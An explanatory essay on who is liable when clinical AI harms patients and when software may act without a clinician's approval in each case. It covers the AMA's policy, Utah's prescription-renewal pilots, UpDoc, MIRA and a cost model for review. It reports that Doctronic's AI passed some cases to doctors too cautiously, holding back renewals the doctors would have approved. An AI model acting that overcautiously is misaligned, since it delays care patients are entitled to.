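The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, adopted new policy on 9 November 2026. It will seek laws that protect doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or who reject its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. When a defective product harms a patient, the AMA wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable instead of the doctor.

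The AMA also wants protection for doctors who used a tool as intended. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, that organisation should be held responsible for any harmful errors that result. AI companies would have to carry enough liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Bettelheim's article on the AMA's campaign describes one of the AMA's examples, in which a system recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor cannot check the inputs.

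*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's liability framework also opposes some vendors' indemnification clauses, which require a customer to cover the vendor's losses if somebody sues. A hospital that signs such a clause may have to pay for a defect it could not have found.

Contracts can also protect vendors by emphasising the doctor's final authority. In a wrongful death case in Alabama, a court did not hold the developer of a heart-screening tool liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. In the United States, describing the doctor as the decision-maker may therefore help a developer's software to qualify for the FDA exemption and protect the company if a patient is harmed, even if the doctor had no time to make a real decision.

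A different proposal would make the AI company the provider of care. The Cicero Institute, an American policy group, has written a model state law under which companies could obtain licences to diagnose, treat or prescribe with AI, in some cases without human supervision of each patient. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) explains that a provider–patient relationship would exist when a patient relies on such a service, so the patient could hold the company responsible. But if the state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence on its own sworn statement. Versions introduced in Idaho and Iowa in 2026 did not pass.

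The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured patient must prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link when the patient shows that it is likely. This should make it easier to sue a developer, though a patient given a low risk score can deteriorate even if the model has no defect.

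### The case for keeping clinicians liable

Doctors would have less reason to check a model's output if they could not be held liable for accepting or rejecting it. They would still have to consider their professional ethics and their licences, but on a busy shift, the possibility of a lawsuit may be one of the few things that makes a careful review worth the delay. Under the AMA's own policy of June 2026, AI should assist doctors under their oversight and not decide autonomously. If doctors want to keep the final decision, it is reasonable to hold them accountable for how they make it.

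An earlier AMA principle also supports some liability for clinicians. According to Nashville Medical News, it assigns liability to whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. That is the developer if the training data is flawed, and usually the hospital if a threshold is badly chosen. But if a nurse can see that a sensor has slipped off a patient's finger, the nurse is best placed to stop the error.

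Harmed patients also need someone to compensate them. In England and Wales, courts have held that software is not a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so a patient harmed by standalone software may not be able to sue its developer under that Act. If Parliament protected doctors before closing this gap, some patients might have nobody to sue except the hospital. The doctors' organisation Medical Protection wants reform because clinicians may face a claim whether they follow bad advice or reject good advice. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) presents the opposing argument from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, that negligence law is flexible enough to handle AI. A court can ask in each case who owed the patient a duty, what standard applied, and whether a breach caused the harm. A doctor who acted reasonably is not liable just because the outcome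 was bad.

That defence depends on courts applying the standard as written. The mock jurors judged the same missed bleed more harshly when software had flagged it, and their answers changed when they were told about false alarms. Better evidence in court might therefore solve part of the problem without any immunity.

The standard of care may change. *Beyond Automation* proposes the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a validated AI tool is so well established, accessible and integrated into care that doctors can reasonably be expected to consider it. After that point, a doctor who ignored the tool might be negligent. The AMA's proposed protection for doctors who choose not to use AI could then cover some who give worse care than their colleagues.

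A narrower law could stop courts from treating disagreement with AI as negligence in itself, and guarantee the defence access to the tool's error rate. The doctor would still be liable if she ignored facts that she had or could easily have checked. If the hospital had given her only 15 seconds for each case, the patient could claim against the hospital for that.

The AMA's proposals are not binding unless legislators adopt them. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* reports that some Democrats in the incoming Congress plan to clarify when technology companies are liable for harmful AI outputs. In October 2026, the Federation of State Medical Boards began work on recommendations for the boards that license and discipline doctors. Those recommendations will also be voluntary, but a board that adopted them could influence what courts consider reasonable care.

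## When a pipeline can act without case-by-case approval

Most rules on oversight and liability assume that a clinician sees each case before anything happens to the patient. Some healthcare software already works without that step, and several American pilot programmes are testing whether more could. Review takes time and money, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how many errors it removes and how serious they are.

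### The case for more automation

A woman who has run out of blood pressure tablets usually needs a prescriber to approve a renewal, and if she has no regular doctor, she has to find one first. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), new patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while software could handle an eligible renewal in minutes. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and another that links missed medication to about 125,000 American deaths a year. Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, because people also miss tablets because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness. But patients without a doctor may have no way to get their tablets unless software can renew them without a prescriber's review.

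The human review that software would replace is not always careful. The memorandum describes covering clinicians who approve queued refill requests with little attention to recent tests, though it notes that national data are limited. In most states, a pharmacist who cannot reach the prescriber may already supply an emergency refill from dispensing records. Software can at least present the same questions to every patient at any hour, whereas clinicians may rush at the end of a shift.

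Review also takes clinicians' time. At two minutes each, 100,000 renewals take more than 3,300 hours to review, about two years of full-time work for one doctor. Doctors could spend those hours with patients who need a diagnosis.

A 2026 viewpoint in JAMA predicts that in "cognitive medical functions" AI alone will probably provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. It also predicts that the gap will widen as AI improves and doctors lose skills. Two of its writers, the head of an AI healthcare company and a technology investor, may profit if the prediction comes true. Still, the finding that doctors using AI often do no better than AI alone gives the prediction some support.

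*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI act alone on some cases and hand the others to a clinician, while still supporting the clinician on those. The AI then needs to be good enough to act alone only on the cases it keeps.

Rajiva Gupta, a hospital doctor in India, sees a similar opportunity where specialists are scarce. But in the Hindustan Times article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, he warns against AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor. An automated service may be much better than nothing for these patients, but it may also make it easier for a government to leave them without a doctor.

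### Five levels of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes a five-level scale for what software may do. The examples below apply the scale to the woman on the surgical ward.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The screen shows her readings and her 11% risk |
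| A1 | Advisory decision support | Software suggests a blood test |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Software prepares the order, and her doctor approves it before it goes to the laboratory |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Software orders the test itself, within limits set by the hospital |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Software manages her tests and treatment for several days and changes its plan as her condition changes |

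Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary. Beyond it, software can prepare an action that is ready to carry out, but a person must still give explicit, informed approval in each case. The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary, beyond which the software may act without that approval. Only this second step takes the decision about an individual patient away from a person. But the first step makes the second easier, because a hospital whose software already prepares complete orders for a doctor to approve can delegate them by removing the approval step.

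The word "informed" matters because if a doctor signs prepared orders without reading them, the software is in practice acting alone, possibly without the limits and audits that a hospital would demand at A3. Orders that go ahead unless a doctor cancels them also belong at A3.

A level applies to one task and action in one workflow, so the same product could be at A3 for blood tests and A1 for antibiotics. Liu and Liu do not treat A4 as a goal and say that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate. They leave to later studies the question of whether different people would give the same system the same level. A level describes how much authority a system has and is not evidence that the system uses that authority safely.

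### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices any change in vision. In 2018 the FDA authorised software from the company now known as Digital Diagnostics to screen for this damage without an eye doctor. IntuitionLabs calls this an autonomous De Novo clearance. De Novo is the FDA's route for new kinds of device.

A member of staff in an ordinary clinic photographs both of the patient's eyes. The software then reports either that she has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the result is negative and she should return in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, it gives no result, and the clinic has to retake them or refer her. The software is not for people who have already been diagnosed with diabetic eye disease, have symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, or are pregnant.

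The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The software detected about 87% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others. If 1,000 people attend screening and 100 have more than mild disease, it will refer 87 of them and miss 13. It will also refer 90 people who do not need to go.

An eye specialist will examine the 90 people referred unnecessarily and correct those errors, though this will use some appointments. No specialist will examine the 13 people with a false negative result unless they develop symptoms or the next screening finds the disease. Referral to a specialist therefore corrects only the false positives. That may be acceptable because the disease usually progresses over years, but a patient who never returns for screening misses the chance to have it found there.

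The FDA has since cleared competing products, including EyeArt in 2020, so this kind of screening is no longer experimental. The software can still only refer patients, not treat them.

### Insulin doses within a doctor's limits

UpDoc is a prescription app that tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a clinician first sets the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose.

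Suppose a doctor starts a man on 10 units of insulin a night, with two more units whenever his last three morning glucose readings average above 130 mg/dL, up to a maximum of 40 units. If the readings average 150, the app tells him to take 12 units. The doctor approved the rule in advance but does not separately approve this dose, so the arrangement fits A3.

Patients talk to the app through a language model, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, according to the law firm Steptoe. The language model therefore cannot make up a dose. It could still cause an error by recording a spoken reading of 115 as 150, because the algorithm would then apply the right rule to the wrong number. Patients inject the insulin themselves, so the last person who could notice the error may also be the least able to notice it.

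The FDA cleared UpDoc as substantially equivalent to an earlier product, the d-Nav System. The clearance summary lists "Clinical Studies" as "Not applicable". The company supplied software tests, and studies in which patients and clinicians operated the app without errors that compromised safety. This is evidence that people can use the app, but it does not show that their diabetes improves. The FDA did review a 13-week study of 289 adults for Insulet's SmartAdjust, a different product that automates insulin dosing for type 2 diabetes.

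UpDoc's clearance also lets the company make certain planned updates without a new application, including changes to the highest maximum dose a clinician can set. The company has to test each update and keep the fixed dosing logic.

People with type 1 diabetes should not use the app. Clinicians can follow patients' readings through a web portal, and Gupta notes that the system may withhold advice or direct a patient to seek help. The FDA cleared the app in December 2025, but UpDoc announced the clearance only in June 2026, according to HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026). The consultancy Innolitics reports that the company then said it was starting its first deployments at major health systems. Cleveland Clinic has decided to pilot the app.

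### Utah's prescription renewals

Since January 2026, Utah has allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions using AI. A 2024 state law lets officials temporarily waive some rules so that companies can test AI under supervision (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026).

A patient verifies her identity and names the drug. The AI checks the earlier prescription and asks about side effects and changes in her health. It may then recommend a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a new treatment or change a dose. The list of eligible drugs covers about 190 common ones and excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. If the AI does not clear a request, the patient can have a free video visit with a doctor, according to Medical Economics (2026).

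The system had not yet acted alone when Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) described it in October, though news reports often call it autonomous. A doctor still had to approve every renewal before it reached the pharmacy, so the pilot was at A2. The plan is to move to A3 after doctors have checked enough renewals. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the requirement as 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by random checks of about 10%, whereas *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives it as the first 250 patients.

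In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It passed the other 28% to a doctor. Origo reports that the doctors thought 69% of these referrals justified and 31% too cautious. For every 1,000 requests, that gives:

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
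|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 193 | 87 |

Without review, the 65 renewals in the top right would have gone to the pharmacy. Some may have been harmless, or even correct if the doctors were wrong. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rated the reported disagreements as "minor-to-moderate" risk at most. It recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They were also judging the AI's recommendations, so automation bias could have made them agree more often. The state has begun an independent review.

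The 91% is well below the 99% match with doctors' treatment plans that Doctronic claimed for its system at launch (Deseret News, 2026). The 99% figure came from urgent care cases, not renewals, which is a good reason to test a system on the task it will perform.

Critics cited in ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor* argue that even a routine renewal is a clinical decision. The policy memorandum partly supports them. Dispensing records show which drugs a patient collected, but may not show that her kidney function has declined or that she is pregnant. The memorandum acknowledges that such changes matter most in long-term treatment, the kind the pilot covers. It still recommends that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full records, because a strict rule would exclude people with no previous doctor and because the riskiest drugs are already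 off the list.

The list was less safe than this suggests. The same memorandum proposes removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and requiring blood tests for patients on certain anticoagulants or on chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The list was meant to leave out drugs that need routine laboratory tests, but it included some for which the state now wanted tests.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and it demanded an immediate shutdown of the pilot. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state kept the pilot running but dropped two drugs.

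A newer Utah pilot will stop requiring prior approval sooner. Nolla Health's app, which began in October 2026, analyses a scan of a patient's face and can prescribe eight topical acne treatments. A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out. For the next 400, the app sends prescriptions without prior review and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor reviews at least 10% of prescriptions once a month. The risks are lower than with heart drugs, but the app can start new treatments, which Doctronic's system may not do. This time the company met the licensing board first, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

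### MIRA and the limits of simulation

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), a system built from language models that attempts most of an emergency department visit. In an isolated copy of a hospital record system, MIRA questioned a simulated patient by chat, ordered tests, made a diagnosis, prescribed drugs and arranged procedures, with nobody approving the steps.

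MIRA diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases correctly, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified doctors working on the same cases under the same conditions. A second group of six doctors, most of them still in training, reached 71.1%. MIRA also requested a physical examination more consistently than the doctors and followed treatment guidelines more often.

MIRA made some errors that would matter if nobody checked its orders. A doctor examined 468 of its prescriptions for 56 patients and found no severe drug interactions, but found that 15 gave the wrong route (how the patient takes the drug, such as by mouth or into a vein). In a separate test on 40 patients with a blood clot in the lung, MIRA admitted all 20 who needed to stay in hospital, but also six of the 20 who could have gone home.

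When the researchers changed the patient's sex in 80 cases, MIRA's diagnostic accuracy fell by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 17.5). The fall was not statistically significant after they corrected for testing six such changes, and they describe MIRA's performance as stable. But 80 cases are too few to rule out a loss that would be serious in a hospital.

The simulation also removed much of what makes emergency medicine difficult. All the cases came from patients admitted to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019 with one of eight diagnoses. The researchers left out patients whose first working diagnosis had been completely different from the final one, although a better diagnostician could help these patients most. They also excluded 26 cases that lacked essential information, a problem that staff have to solve on a real shift.

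The simulated patient answered from a history that a doctor had already written up, so its answers were more orderly than those of a frightened person who forgets which tablets he takes. MIRA requested findings that a doctor had recorded years earlier instead of examining anyone. Nothing it did could make a patient better or worse, so the study measured agreement with records and guidelines rather than effects on patients' health.

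The doctors also worked under these artificial conditions, and working by chat may have hindered them more than it hindered MIRA. The cases come from a widely used research database, so some may have been in the models' training data. But MIRA's planning tool used a version of o1, an OpenAI model series from 2024. A newer model might well score higher, though it would still need a trial with real patients.

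Ferber and colleagues expect the first real uses to be narrow, frequent tasks under a doctor's review, such as checking which drugs a patient was taking before admission. They did not test doctors reviewing MIRA's decisions, so the study cannot show how many of MIRA's errors a reviewer would catch.

### When review is worth its cost

Suppose an organisation has a large class of similar decisions, such as prescription renewals. The model is wrong in 2.0% of cases, and a clinician's review brings this down to 1.2%. Review costs $25 per case, which covers her time and the inconvenience of the delay. Let L be the average cost of an error in dollars, including the harm to the patient. Then:

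expected cost without review = 0.020 × L

expected cost with review = 0.012 × L + 25

Review is worth having when it saves more than it costs:

0.008 × L > 25, or L > 25 / 0.008 = 3,125

Reviewing 10,000 cases costs $250,000 and prevents 80 errors, or $3,125 per error prevented. That is too much if a typical error is an unnecessary text message, but cheap if a typical error puts someone in hospital.

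| Change to the example | Review is worth having if an error costs more than |
|---|---|
| None | $3,125 |
| Review costs $5 instead of $25 | $625 |
| Review reduces errors only to 1.8% | $12,500 |
| Review removes no errors | Never |
| Delay harms 3 patients in 1,000 as badly as an error would | $5,000 |
| Delay harms 8 patients in 1,000 as badly as an error would | Never |

A pipeline with clinician review costs $25 more per case than one without it, but makes just as many mistakes if the clinician approves everything or overturns as many correct outputs as wrong ones. High stakes are a reason to improve such a review or have the clinician decide without the model, not to keep the review as it is.

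Delay affects whether review is worthwhile because it can hurt the patients review is meant to protect. If three in every 1,000 patients come to serious harm because they run out of tablets while waiting, review still prevents eight errors, for a net gain of five. At eight harms per 1,000, the net gain is zero.

The result also depends on whose costs the organisation counts. According to the Utah memorandum, Doctronic's terms of service limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. If an error could cost a company only $200, review in this example would cost it $25 per case and save it $1.60. The company would have no financial reason to pay for review, even if the average error cost patients $50,000. The state's AI office proposed exempting renewals in the pilot from the limit and deleting a clause that denied liability for malpractice.

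### What the calculation leaves out

The average cost of an error in a small pilot can leave out rare, irreversible harm. Suppose that of 200 errors in 10,000 cases, 199 cost $100 each and one causes a death, which the organisation values at $5 million. The average error then costs about $25,100, well above the threshold. But a pilot of 250 cases has only about a 2.5% chance of including the death, so the organisation would probably estimate the cost of an error at $100 and conclude that review was a waste of money. It also needs to know whether a reviewer would catch the fatal error, which matters far more than how many of the other 199 she would catch. People who reject any price on a life can reasonably demand review wherever an error could kill, as long as the review works.

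The sum also treats errors as separate events. A tired doctor's mistakes mostly affect her own patients, whereas a faulty software update can repeat one mistake for everyone who takes a particular drug. Suppose the update produces 40 wrong prescriptions in a month, and a doctor checks a random 10% of all prescriptions at the end of the month. She has a 98% chance of seeing at least one of the 40, but only after all of them have gone out.

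Some errors are never discovered. A patient whose kidneys are slowly failing may not connect this with a drug that software renewed. If the organisation hears about only half the errors in each pipeline, the true rates are 4.0% and 2.4%, and review is worthwhile once an error costs more than about $1,560. An organisation that relies on complaints to count errors will therefore automate too much.

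The calculation also leaves out deskilling, which does its harm when the system fails and clinicians have to take over, rather than in any single case.

### Conditions for delegating a decision

In October 2026 the American Medical Association published a framework for AI that performs clinical functions. Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that its principle is that AI should earn clinical authority through evidence and keep it through performance. Liu and Liu suggest two documents that could put this into practice. An "automation scope of practice" records what the software may do and under which conditions. An "autonomy safety case" links that permission to evidence from the place where the software will work and to the remaining risks.

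The pilots and the cost calculation suggest six conditions for letting software act without approval in each case.

1. Software can enforce the limits. "The same drug at the same dose for up to 90 days" is a rule that it can check, but "low-risk renewals" is not. If safety depends on a recent kidney test, the software must be able to see the result and must not act without it.

2. Someone can correct an error before it does serious harm. An unnecessary eye referral passes this test easily. A wrong insulin dose may not, which is why the maximum dose matters so much. A 30-day renewal also leaves less time for harm than a 90-day one.

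3. The system has handled enough cases of the same kind under review. If doctors find no serious errors in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 250 cases it could be 1.2%. To show with reasonable confidence that it is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error.

4. Patients do at least as well as they would under the realistic alternative. For most, this is human review as clinicians actually carry it out, including the wait. For people without a doctor it may be no treatment.

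5. Staff are available for the cases that the software passes on. At the rate in Utah's early data, they would have 280 for every 1,000 requests.

6. A named organisation is liable for the pipeline's errors, and somebody independent audits a random sample. The sample should include cases in which the software did nothing, or nobody will find the missed eye disease.

### Conditions for withdrawing permission

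The organisation should decide before launch what will end or reduce the software's authority, because afterwards it will have savings to protect. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions that supported it no longer hold. In practice, the responses might be:

| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| Data that the rule requires are missing for one patient | Send the case to a clinician |
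| A data feed fails, or nobody is available to take referrals | Suspend the affected actions |
| The developer releases a new version of the model | Return to approval of every case (A2) until it passes the original test |
| Audits find too many errors | Return to A2 while someone investigates |
| A patient suffers serious harm that the limits should have prevented | Stop the action, search past cases for the same fault and contact those patients |

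Permission can be withdrawn for one action at a time. Utah removed two drugs from Doctronic's list without closing the pilot, for example.

An organisation has to define "too many errors" as a number. Suppose it accepts an error rate of 2% and audits 200 cases a month, so it expects about four errors in each audit. If it acts when an audit finds nine or more, it will have a false alarm about once in 50 months. But if the true rate doubles to 4%, each audit has only a 41% chance of triggering a response. Lowering the trigger to seven errors raises that chance to 69%, but also increases false alarms to about one every nine months. Where errors can cause serious harm, the extra false alarms are probably worth accepting, or the organisation can pay for larger audits.

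A return to A2 also requires enough clinicians to approve the cases. If the pipeline handles 1,000 requests a day but the organisation has kept only enough staff to review 300, the organisation will have to make patients wait or leave a faulty system running. It could arrange cover from another provider in advance, or decide which patients can safely wait. If it can do neither, it should delegate fewer decisions to begin with.
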